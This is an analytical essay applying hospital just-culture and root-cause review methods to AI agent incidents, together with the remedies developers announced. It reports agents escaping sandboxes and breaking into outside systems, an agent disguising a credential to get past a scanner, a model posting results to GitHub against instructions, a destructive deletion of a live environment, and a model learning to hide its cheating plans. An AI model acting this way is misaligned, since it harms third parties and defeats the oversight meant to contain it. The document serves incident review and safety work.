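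The high score on Flash is largely due to short runs, since a random guess among three steps would be right a third of the time. The Mythos 5 transcript has 1,881 actions, while the longest run in the collection has 130 steps.

Some of AgentRx's mistakes resemble those of a hurried human reviewer. In one run, an agent wrongly assumed it had downloaded a PDF and based all its later plans on that assumption. AgentRx mistook a symptom for the cause when it attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51.

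The benchmark rewards a tool for naming one step, a more basic limitation that better accuracy would not remove. The annotators marked every failure in a run and then chose the critical one. The 44 Magentic-One runs contained 295 failures, or nearly seven each. For an incident review, the full list is probably more useful than the one failure chosen from it. That choice also depends on how "critical" is defined. In one run that both benchmarks include, Who&When marks a failure from which the agent recovered, while Barke and colleagues mark a later one. When they ran AgentRx on another 1,022 runs, it produced a critical step and a root-cause category for every one. The tool is therefore built to find a single root cause, the same fault that Peerally and colleagues criticized.

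A single step can still be enough to explain a failure. If an agent misreads a number and passes it on to a customer, a developer who wants to repair the agent may only need to know where the misreading happened. Replays can test whether that is enough. The developer corrects the step and runs the agent many times from there, and also runs it from the beginning to see whether it reaches the same failure by another route. If the failure disappears in both tests, and no other safeguard should have caught the error, the single step is an adequate explanation.

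Reducing each of the Claude incidents to a single step would have left out most of the conditions in the table above. The connection was open and the scope was missing before the first action, and no transcript showed that the monitor was missing. None of AgentRx's nine categories covers a monitor that nobody switched on. AgentRx also diagnoses only runs that failed at their task, so if Mythos 5 had found its hidden data through the malicious package, the run would have counted as a success.

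The idea of an unrecoverable step also assumes that nobody intervenes, but a timely reminder of the scope usually stopped Mythos 5, even after it had begun to act harmfully. Correcting one step may not be enough. In replays where Anthropic gave the research model unambiguous evidence that its targets were real, the model never attacked them, but it always looked for another target that might be simulated.

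## Deciding who is responsible

A list of the conditions that contributed to an incident does not determine who is responsible for it. In the Claude cases, two companies misunderstood each other about an internet connection, Anthropic's prompts set no limits, and the models broke into other people's systems. Many hospitals assign responsibility using just culture, a form of accountability that distinguishes between honest errors, risky choices and recklessness, and does not punish honest errors.

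### How hospitals judge conduct

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, helped bring the idea into health care with *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001). Hospitals now commonly teach a version with three categories.

| Category | Meaning | Usual response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | A slip or mistake that the person did not choose | Console the person and fix the conditions | A nurse picks up the wrong one of two similar vials |
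| At-risk behavior | A choice whose risk the person does not see, or wrongly thinks justified | Coach the person and remove the reason for the shortcut | A nurse skips a barcode scan because the scanner is slow |
| Reckless behavior | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Discipline | A surgeon operates after drinking |

The response depends on the choice, not on the harm that followed. A nurse who skips the scan should get the same coaching whether the patient dies or is unharmed, although hindsight bias makes this hard.

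James Reason's *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) popularized the substitution test, which the psychologist Neil Johnston had proposed. Reviewers imagine a different person in the same position, with comparable training and experience and only the information available at the time. If that person would probably have done the same, blaming the individual achieves nothing.

The English health service built both ideas into *A just culture guide* (2018). Managers were to use it only when they already had a concern about someone's conduct, and to consider each person separately. They worked through five tests in order:

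1. **Deliberate harm.** Did the person intend to cause harm?
2. **Health.** Did illness or substance abuse play a part?
3. **Foresight.** Was there a protocol or accepted practice, did it work and did staff routinely follow it, and did the person knowingly depart from it?
4. **Substitution.** Would peers have acted the same way? Had the person missed training that peers received, or had senior staff failed to supervise?
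5. **Mitigation.** Were there other significant mitigating circumstances?

If there was no workable rule, or if peers would have done the same, the guide advised against action that singled out the individual.

### Does just culture change what staff report?

Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report their own errors confidentially and without punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900, but the law also made it an offense not to report, so immunity alone cannot explain the increase.

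Results in hospitals are weaker. Edwards (2018), in *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety in US Hospitals*, found that about four in five of the hospitals surveyed had adopted just culture, but saw little sign that staff had become less afraid of punishment. In England, Kaur, de Boer and colleagues (2019) studied Mersey Care, an NHS trust that had gone further by asking who had been hurt and what they needed. *Restorative Just Culture* describes more reporting and fewer suspensions after the change, but the study had no comparison group, so other changes at the trust may explain part of these results.

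A hospital's promise also does not bind a prosecutor. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, took the wrong drug from an automated cabinet after overriding its controls, and the patient died. Vaught admitted the mistake at once. A jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide in 2022, and the judge gave her three years' probation. The substitution test gives no clear answer in her case. Vaught said nurses at the hospital routinely overrode the cabinet, so her peers would probably have done that too. But prosecutors pointed to several later warnings, including one on the vial's cap, that most nurses might have noticed.

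Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, has long argued that someone with authority has to draw the line between error and recklessness, because the act itself doesn't settle it. Dekker and James Nyce object in *Just Culture: "Evidence", Power and Algorithms* (2013) that decision trees make this exercise of power look like measurement. The person drawing the line usually works for the organization that bought the slow scanner, and the NHS guide's five tests examine an individual member of staff, not the people who set the budget. Wachter and Pronovost worry about the opposite failure in *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009), and argue that hospitals should penalize clinicians who persistently ignore effective safety rules, such as hand washing.

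An AI company that adopts just culture will also have this problem. It should have someone outside the team, and ideally outside the company, judge the conduct of its staff, and it should ask the same questions about managers' decisions.

### What the tests mean for an agent

Some of the five tests need only small changes to apply to an agent. Reviewers can search a transcript for signs that harm was the goal. Instead of checking for illness, they can check whether the agent was the intended version, whether the software had dropped part of its input, and whether it had read hostile instructions on a web page.

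The foresight test is harder to apply. None of the prompts in the Claude incidents named the systems in scope, and the lack of a rule would usually clear a hospital employee. But the test also covers accepted practice, and professional security testers get written permission before they attack anything. Whether the agent "knowingly" departed from a rule may depend on which moment is examined. In the invented invoice case, far fewer copies cited the customer's instruction after the server's reply than before it.

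The substitution test becomes an experiment. With a nurse, reviewers have to imagine the comparable colleague. With an agent, they can put other models at the same point in the transcript and count what they do. Rerunning the same model answers a separate question, how typical the act was of that model. The two results together suggest where to look first:

| Result | Where to look first |
|---|---|
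| The model usually repeats the act, and so do most others | The task, tools and environment, and whoever set them up |
| The model usually repeats the act, but most others hold back | The model's training, and the decision to use it |
| The model rarely repeats the act | Safeguards against rare events, including how many runs went ahead with nobody watching |

By this guide, Claude Mythos 5's decision to publish its package points towards training, because most of the other models Anthropic compared held back more often when continuing from the same point. This result only helps set priorities. The model's bad tendency does not reduce the responsibility of whoever should have checked the connection, which was still open.

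Passing the test also means something different for a model than for a nurse. It is unfair to punish one nurse for a mistake that every nurse would have made. But if every model would have broken into the same company, fairness to the model is hardly the concern, and all their developers have something to fix. Models from one developer may share training data and methods, so the fact that they behave the same way is weak evidence that the act was reasonable. Reviewers could add a human comparison by giving the original task to experienced security testers who do not know how the run ended.

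### Can a model be reckless?

Anthropic calls its models' behavior reckless, and defines recklessness as a tendency to keep trying to solve a task "even when this could lead to harm". It also calls Mythos 5's assessment of its surroundings negligent. The model never systematically tested whether it was on the real internet, although its plan required steps that were unlikely to be part of an exercise. It tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. After publishing the package, it used credentials leaked by a security company's scanner to enter that company's live database.

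The best argument for the word "reckless" is that "mistake" would hide a pattern. In replays, the model went ahead while acknowledging that its target might be real, so correcting a false belief would not have been enough. Calling the pattern reckless directs attention to training and gives anyone deciding whether to use the model a warning about what it may do elsewhere.

Anthropic's definition of "reckless" is looser than the one hospitals use. Under Marx's scheme, a reckless person consciously disregards a risk, while someone who wrongly thinks the risk is justified is engaging in at-risk behavior. Mythos 5's early answers, which often acknowledged possible harm, fit the stricter definition of "reckless". Its later insistence that everything was simulated fits at-risk behavior better, if it was sincere. A reviewer can avoid this dispute by reporting what the model did and under what conditions,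 and by stating which definition of "reckless" applies.

A more serious objection is that blaming a model serves no useful purpose. A model cannot compensate a victim, and there is little reason to think the threat of discipline would make other models careful. Withdrawing the model may look like dismissing the culprit while the training process that produced it continues. Helen Nissenbaum warned in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) that people blame computers partly to avoid explaining their own role.

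The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* makes this case about the Claude incidents. It calls the matter "a problem in the evaluation supply chain" because one partner had built all the tests, and concludes that companies had too little control over the places where they deliberately run models without safeguards. But it also acknowledges that the model defended a false premise against contrary evidence, and better supplier management would not fix that.

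Whether blaming the model is an evasion depends largely on who does it. Anthropic gave an operational explanation in July, then attributed the actions to the models' recklessness in September. In doing so it took on more responsibility, because it had trained the models, whereas a contractor was partly involved in the open connection. A company that had only bought access to the same model could call it reckless to excuse its own failure to limit what the agent could reach. A finding about a model's tendency should therefore always name the people who trained the model, chose it or gave it access, and the decision each of them made.

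### The people around the agent

At least five parties may have contributed to an agent incident, and each controlled something different.

| Party | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, testing and release | Anthropic released the version of Mythos 5 trained without tasks that reward accepting failure |
| Deploying organization | Permissions, monitoring and where the agent runs | OpenAI ran its agents with access to a shared package server |
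| Test partner | The test environment | Irregular built the exercises in the Claude incidents |
| Person who gave the instruction | The task and its stated limits | Jason Lemkin told Replit's agent to change nothing without permission |
| Person who approved the action | Whether one particular step goes ahead | An engineer accepts an agent's request to delete a folder |

One organization may fill several of these roles. Anthropic was the developer, the deployer and the author of the instructions in its own tests, so it could not avoid responsibility by assigning it to another role. Lemkin's instruction was clear, so there is little to blame him for as its author, though someone might still ask why the agent could reach a live database.

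With this many contributors, each can truthfully say that the others also failed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to identify who is responsible for it. Dixon-Woods and Pronovost applied the idea to hospitals in *Patient Safety and the Problem of Many Hands* (2016).

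OpenAI's July incident fits the description well. According to the company's technical report, by late May an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27 a security alert led other responders to the same kind of activity, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. When testing resumed in July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the message board's significance. Two employees had also warned executives months before the attack that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly, according to a congressional letter described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time.

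This sequence could have happened without any one person being reckless, but a reviewer should not conclude that nobody was responsible. Thompson argued for judging each official on their own contribution, including what they knew and could have done. Here that means asking whether the June responders had the authority to stop the test, whether they had a duty to tell anyone, and who decided that speed outweighed the employees' warning. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) extended this to the board by asking when its Safety and Security Committee learned of the breaches and what part it played in overseeing the investigation.

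Lawmakers have pointed to different causes. In a reply to OpenAI's letter of August 31, the Office of Representative Greg Casar emphasized security errors by OpenAI and flaws in third-party software. Casar also led the letter of October 29, which attributed the incidents to "alignment issues with your models". Both explanations lead back to decisions at OpenAI, which trained the models and ran the tests.

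### Blaming the nearest person

A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming the operator protects the system's reputation. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) includes the case of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

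The person who approves an agent's actions is especially exposed to this. Suppose an engineer receives 200 approval requests a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous. The engineer will see a dangerous request about once every 50 working days. If the engineer approves it, the log will show their name beside the approval, and an investigator could easily write "user approved deletion" and stop there.

Before assigning responsibility to an approver, the investigator should look at what the screen displayed, how long the approver had to decide, whether they had the expertise to recognize the danger, and what would have happened if they had refused. An approver bears much more responsibility if the request read "delete the customer's production database" than if it read "run cleanup script". The investigator could apply the substitution test to the approver too, by giving other engineers a day's worth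 of the same requests, including the dangerous one, and seeing whether they approve it.

### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an outage while engineers were using Kiro, the company's coding agent. The Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) made this public in February, and Amazon published a rebuttal on February 20 that differs from the article on several points.

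| | Employees' account in the Financial Times | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error: a misconfigured role gave too much access |
| Extent | 13 hours, affecting a system that customers used | A "brief" interruption to one service, in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Other outages | An earlier one involved another tool, Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |

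Amazon identified the service as Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, and argued that the same fault could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. Its statement does not mention the deletion. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company called AI's involvement a "coincidence".

Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same error, but replied that in this case an agent had. Each side uses a version of the substitution test. Amazon is right that a role with excessive access is dangerous whoever holds it. That access made the deletion possible, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose to delete a live environment or show whether an engineer would have done the same.

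The NHS questions help to organize what the public accounts leave open:

| Test | The engineer | Kiro |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate harm | Nobody alleges it | Nobody alleges it |
| Health or working order | Nothing reported | Unknown: Amazon has not published the transcript |
| Foresight | AWS made peer review mandatory only afterwards. It is not public whether the engineer knew how much access the role gave | Unknown: the agent's instructions are not public |
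| Substitution | Colleagues might well have done the same | Untested in public |
| Mitigation | Amazon wanted staff to use AI tools | Not applicable |

The evidence that the engineer's peers would also have let the agent proceed is indirect but fairly strong. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the report that the tools had an operator's permissions and no mandatory peer review. A senior employee described at least two outages in which engineers let an agent work without intervening. The Financial Times also reported that Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and tracked adoption closely. The case for singling out this engineer is weak if letting the agent proceed was ordinary practice.

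"User error" is therefore an incomplete finding even if every fact in Amazon's statement is correct. The user was an Amazon employee, and somebody at Amazon had configured the role. Hospital reviewers would have to explain why the error happened. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that the earlier process relied too heavily on one person. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that does not involve the product. The employees who spoke to the newspaper may have had their own motives, since some were skeptical of AI tools.

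Amazon could settle much of this by experiment. It could restore a copy of the environment, give Kiro the original request 100 times with the same role, and give the same task to 50 engineers who had not heard about the outage. If Kiro deleted the environment in 40 runs and only one engineer did, the claim that any tool could have caused the outage would be true but misleading. If Kiro and the engineers almost never deleted it, the outage would look more like bad luck combined with excessive access.

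Corey Quinn, who writes about AWS, saw the tone of Amazon's rebuttals as a problem in itself. Quinn (2026) notes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Amazon published another rebuttal on March 11, about later outages on its shopping site. In a passage reproduced on the weblog jmason.ie, Quinn argues that a healthy engineering culture would accept that an AI tool had contributed and explain what it was changing. Amazon did list a change in its first statement, and in its second it acknowledged that its own systems had let a user error spread further than it should have, which is closer to a causal statement than "user error" alone.

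### Keeping learning apart from liability

People speak less freely if a lawyer may later use their words against them. In the United States, under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, courts generally cannot demand safety analyses that a hospital has sent to a listed patient safety organization. The Act does not protect original records, so a patient who sues can still obtain the medical chart, but usually not the discussion of what the staff might have done better.

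AI companies have no equivalent law, and involving lawyers gives only partial protection. In 2020 a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had overseen the report, but the court found that the bank would have needed a similar one for business reasons anyway.

A company can still separate the two tasks by having one team reconstruct the incident and recommend changes while other people decide on discipline and compensation. Both groups may use the transcripts and logs, but interview notes stay with the first team as far as the law allows. Victims should not have to wait for the review to end to discuss compensation with the company. The factual timeline should be available to both the victims and the company, so that separating the tasks doesn't keep the facts from victims.

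Courts have so far been unreceptive to the idea that an AI system is responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after traveling. The airline's policy did not allow this. Before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees.

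The decision does not bind other courts, and a chatbot that gives wrong information is a simpler case than an agent that breaks into a company. Under a later California statute, in effect from January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault.

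The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further for consumers. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes the product was defective, so a developer that has deleted its transcripts could be worse off than one that kept them. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

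The directive would have done little for the victims of the 2026 break-ins, because only natural persons can claim under it and it excludes property and data used for professional purposes. Hugging Face would have to rely on contract, negligence or other national law. A person would have a better case if an agent had destroyed their family photographs. A separate proposal on AI liability would have made it easier to bring claims based on fault, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

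### Can staff speak to investigators?

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and that Korbak had been METR's technical contact.

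OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the details or link the dismissals to METR. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert. It adds that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting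 room, which may help explain why the company was so concerned about secrecy.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email. She said it had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked IT to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its interests. In a joint letter published on October 8, they warned that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak and could be used to justify restricting outside auditors.

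The public evidence is not enough to determine which account is right. To apply the foresight test, an investigator would still need to know what the rule allowed staff to tell METR and Redwood, whether someone whose job was to answer their questions could follow it in practice, and whether the three knowingly broke it. The substitution test would require comparing Korbak's messages with those of other employees who dealt with METR. An independent adjudicator could examine all this without publishing trade secrets.

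OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling how employees share model designs, even with people they trust. Disappearing messages would also be a poor way to communicate with an investigator, since they destroy part of the record. But even if the dismissals were justified, staff who cannot see the reasons for them may conclude that cooperating with an investigator is dangerous, and will then tell the next investigator less.

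Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. A promise that broad would be hard to apply without a definition of safety information. Before an outside investigation starts, a company can be more precise by stating in writing what staff may disclose and to whom, as Anthropic's agreement with METR does in part. The company can also provide a channel that keeps a record of disclosures, and require an independent review before it disciplines anyone for contact with the investigators.

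## Choosing corrective actions and checking that they work

Once reviewers know what contributed to an incident and who controlled each condition, they have to choose what to change. Hospitals have often done this badly. Many of their reviews end with advice to staff, and few hospitals find out whether the advice helped.

### How hospitals rank remedies

The action hierarchy in *RCA2* sorts remedies into three levels by how little they depend on people's memory and attention.

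| Level | Types of action | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Changes to buildings or equipment, simpler processes, standard equipment, visible involvement by leaders | Replace the revolving door where frail patients fall with a powered sliding door |
| Intermediate | Independent repetition, lower workload, software alerts, checklists, practice in simulations | Have two nurses calculate a high-risk dose separately |
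| Weaker | Double checks, warnings, new policies, ordinary training | Send a memo reminding nurses to inspect drip sites every two hours |

Behrhorst and colleagues compare the strongest corrective actions to a gas pump whose diesel nozzle does not fit a gasoline car. Designers call this kind of constraint a forcing function. A warning label on the pump would be weaker because it would help only the drivers who read it.

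Teachers of the method do not always agree on how strong an action is. For test results that doctors overlook, *The Evolution of Root Cause Analysis* (Behrhorst, Gale and Van, 2025) rates an automatic flag in the patient's electronic record as a strong action and an updated policy as a weak one. But the hierarchy places software alerts in the middle, because a busy doctor can dismiss them. A team unsure where a remedy belongs can ask what would happen if somebody ignored it.

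### What hospitals choose in practice

*Our Current Approach to Root Cause Analysis* (2017), by Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, examined 302 reviews from one large academic medical institution. The reviews produced 731 proposed solutions over eight years. Training made up 20% of them, process changes another 20%, and reinforcement of existing policy 15%. Several types of event kept happening despite repeated reviews.

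In *Are Root Cause Analyses Recommendations Effective and Sustainable?* (2018), Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues graded 1,137 recommendations from 227 reviews in the Australian state of Victoria. They rated 8% as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak. In 72% of the reviews, the team made no strong recommendation. This is probably because a review team can arrange a training session itself before its deadline, but needs money and somebody else's approval for new equipment.

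There is little evidence that the reviews prevent recurrence. Wu, Lipshutz and Pronovost pointed this out in *Effectiveness and Efficiency of Root Cause Analysis in Medicine* (2008), when American hospitals had already been doing the reviews for a decade. Martin-Delgado and colleagues searched the literature for *How Much of Root Cause Analysis Translates into Improved Patient Safety* (2020) and included 21 studies, only two of which showed to some extent that the reviews had made patients safer.

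Reviews are hard to evaluate partly because the events they are meant to prevent are rare. A hospital that operates on the wrong patient once every five years on average has a 37% chance of going any five years without such an event, even if its reviewers' recommendations have no effect. A hospital therefore cannot conclude from a few years without an event that its reviews work, although the lack of evidence for reviews does not prove them useless.

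The ranking is based more on engineering experience than on trials. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods argue in *Learning from High Risk Industries May Not Be Straightforward* (2018) that hospitals cannot simply copy the ranking from other industries, since a control ranked as weak may change how a whole team works. It is better to treat an action's level as a first guess about its reliability and then measure the result.

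### A hierarchy for agents

An AI agent may find a reason not to follow a rule, though it does not forget rules the way a tired nurse does. A ranking of remedies for agents should therefore favor those that depend least on the agent's cooperation and on a person noticing a problem in time.

| Remedy | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remove access the task does not need | Stronger | An agent cannot use a permission it lacks, whatever it believes about its situation |
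| Isolate the environment | Stronger, if it has several independent layers | It needs no cooperation from the agent, but one unknown flaw can defeat a single layer |
| Block forbidden actions automatically | Intermediate | It works before the harm occurs, but only if the software recognizes the action |
| Make the task solvable, or offer a way to stop | Intermediate | It removes a reason to break the rules, but the agent still has to take the exit |
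| Require human approval | Intermediate for a few important steps, weaker for hundreds a day | The approver has to understand each request |
| Monitor the run | Intermediate if someone can stop it in time, weaker if they read it afterwards | It depends on detection and on a quick response |
| State limits in the prompt | Weaker | The agent has to keep applying them throughout the run |
| Give guidance to staff | Weaker | It relies on memory |

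Removing an agent's access ranks above isolating the agent because it leaves less to defend. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, the sealed computing environment in which its agents ran, but the agents still got out through unknown flaws in a software service that the sandbox allowed them to use. An agent with no connection to that service could not have used those flaws.

Automatic blocking resembles a forcing function, but software can misjudge an action, and a persistent agent may try again. In one case at OpenAI, a scanner stopped an agent from using a credential, and the agent disguised the credential until the scanner no longer recognized it. Anthropic has since introduced a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, alerts a person and ends the task, which prevents the agent from trying again.

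Live monitoring with a human response is slower. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a goal of alerting staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The whole process can therefore take an hour, which is about how long Claude Mythos 5's malicious package took to reach 15 real systems. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, so a company under pressure will be tempted to cut it.

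Making sure that tasks can be solved may deserve more attention than it usually gets. The test that led to the Hugging Face attack had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI, these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This may be partly because agents work longer on hard tasks. But a developer can check in advance whether a task has any permitted solution.

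Ranking prompts as the weakest kind of corrective action is open to challenge. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of a released product. Few hospital remedies of any strength have such a large effect. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the test doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the prompt, and the reported reduction may be the best case. In Anthropic's replays, the effect of a reminder about scope faded within a few turns. Limits in a prompt take almost no effort to add and every task should have them, but nobody should rely on them alone to prevent serious harm.

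### Where retraining belongs

Retraining has no counterpart in the hospital hierarchy. The best argument for calling it a stronger action is that it affects every copy of the new version, including copies working in places the developer never thought to isolate, while a barrier around one test environment affects only the copies working there.

Nobody can confirm a repair by inspecting the model, so developers have to infer whether it worked from samples of behavior, often in tests that the model may recognize as tests. Training can also teach a model to conceal a habit, as happened when OpenAI penalized a model for writing about its plans to cheat. Evidence of a repair covers only the version tested, so developers need new evidence after further training.

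A reasonable compromise is to classify retraining as a weaker action until the developer has measured its effect in situations that were not part of the training, and as an intermediate action after that. Wherever the possible harm is serious, retraining should accompany a containment measure. Containment alone is also inadequate, because the agent keeps the tendency and can act on it in the next environment where containment has a gap.

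Going back to an earlier version is easier to justify than adding corrective training. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training because the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a copy from before the model had learned these habits. It also changed the training tasks, since they could have taught the model the same habits again.

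### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

Anthropic described its remedies on August 31, 2026. OpenAI described its own in stages, starting on July 20 with *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which dealt with an earlier problem in internal use. The August posts responded mainly to the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on November 18. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarizes the November measures. The table sorts the main changes by the ranking above.

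| Company and date | Change | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | Stronger isolation for high-risk internal tests | Stronger |
| | Software that blocks escape attempts and ends the task | Intermediate |
| | Partners asked to confirm before each test that it is sealed and solvable | Intermediate |
| | Limits written into every prompt as instructions | Weaker |
| | Stricter criteria for dismissing warnings about training tasks | Weaker |
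| OpenAI, July | A monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it | Intermediate |
| | Training to remember instructions during long runs | Retraining |
| | A better view of long runs for users | Weaker |
| OpenAI, August | Several separate layers of isolation and less outbound access | Stronger |
| | Monitoring of reasoning in more training and testing, with alerts to staff | Intermediate |
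| | Training to stop safely at broken tasks and distrust unauthorized instructions | Retraining |
| | Clearer rules on who responds and who can stop or restart a run | Weaker |
| 日本時事新聞 on OpenAI, November | Training in environments without an internet connection | Stronger |
| | An automatic stop if a model reaches the internet, and a halt to output within 35 seconds of an order | Intermediate |

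Both companies took stronger actions as well as weaker ones, which most of the Victorian reviews did not do. The comparison is somewhat biased in the companies' favor, because software is easier to rebuild than a hospital ward and the companies chose which changes to publish.

A weaker action can still be necessary if it addresses a problem that a stronger one does not. For example, better isolation would not address the advice in June to let OpenAI's test continue, but clearer rules on who can stop a run would.

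Anthropic's rules for partners are harder to classify as stronger or weaker actions. Anthropic asks outside testers to isolate their environments. Isolation would be a stronger action, but a request to another company is only a policy until someone checks that the company has complied. Anthropic wants partners to verify the setup before every evaluation. It also tells them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

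Both companies also paused work. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. A pause prevents incidents while it lasts and gives engineers time, but it does not by itself reduce the risk after work resumes.

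Even a large effort can miss the area where the danger is. In April, before the incidents came to light, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. *RCA2* counts this kind of tangible involvement by leaders as a stronger action. Anthropic later acknowledged that the effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the break-ins happened.

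TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* reports that an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment on September 20 and that the mechanism for stopping it failed. In August, OpenAI had listed a tool for halting evaluations quickly among its remedies, under the heading "Changes made", although it wrote that the tool was still in development. The escape therefore does not prove that the August plan was wrong, but readers of such lists should distinguish completed changes from planned ones.

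### A measure, a target, an owner and a date

*RCA2* requires these four things for every action. For the invented case of the invoice agent that deleted a customer's files, the plan might look like this:

| Action | Measure | Target | Owner | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the agent an account that can only read files | Deletion commands that succeed from that account | 0 of 50 different commands | Head of infrastructure | April 10 |
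| Stop the server from announcing permissions the task does not need | Replays in which the agent tries to delete something | At most 25 of 100, down from 60 | Lead engineer for the agent | April 24 |
| Compare the agent's summary with the server log before the customer sees it | Planted false statements that the software catches | 95 of 100 | Product manager | May 8 |

Each measure tests the effect of its action. The second row counts attempts to delete files, even though the first action should make them harmless. If the agent still tends to delete files, that will matter as soon as it works with another account.

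The plan also needs a check for unwanted effects. If the read-only account causes many legitimate jobs to fail, an engineer will probably restore the old one. The head of infrastructure should count those failures and review them a month later.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave no target or completion date for most of the changes they announced in August. A public post doesn't need to name the employees responsible, but an outside reviewer should ask for the internal plan that does. OpenAI's 35-second limit is a welcome exception because anyone with access could test it. The company could order halts at random times and record the delays. It would need 59 successful drills in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 5%.

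### Tests built from past incidents

A developer can turn an incident into a permanent test and run it on every new model. OpenAI reported doing this in July with a model designed to work alone for long periods. During one internal exercise, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the exercise's public instructions said to post them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub.

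OpenAI paused internal access to the model and used this and other failures to write new tests. It says that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behavior in real use. It also recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. As of July 20, several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention since the restoration.

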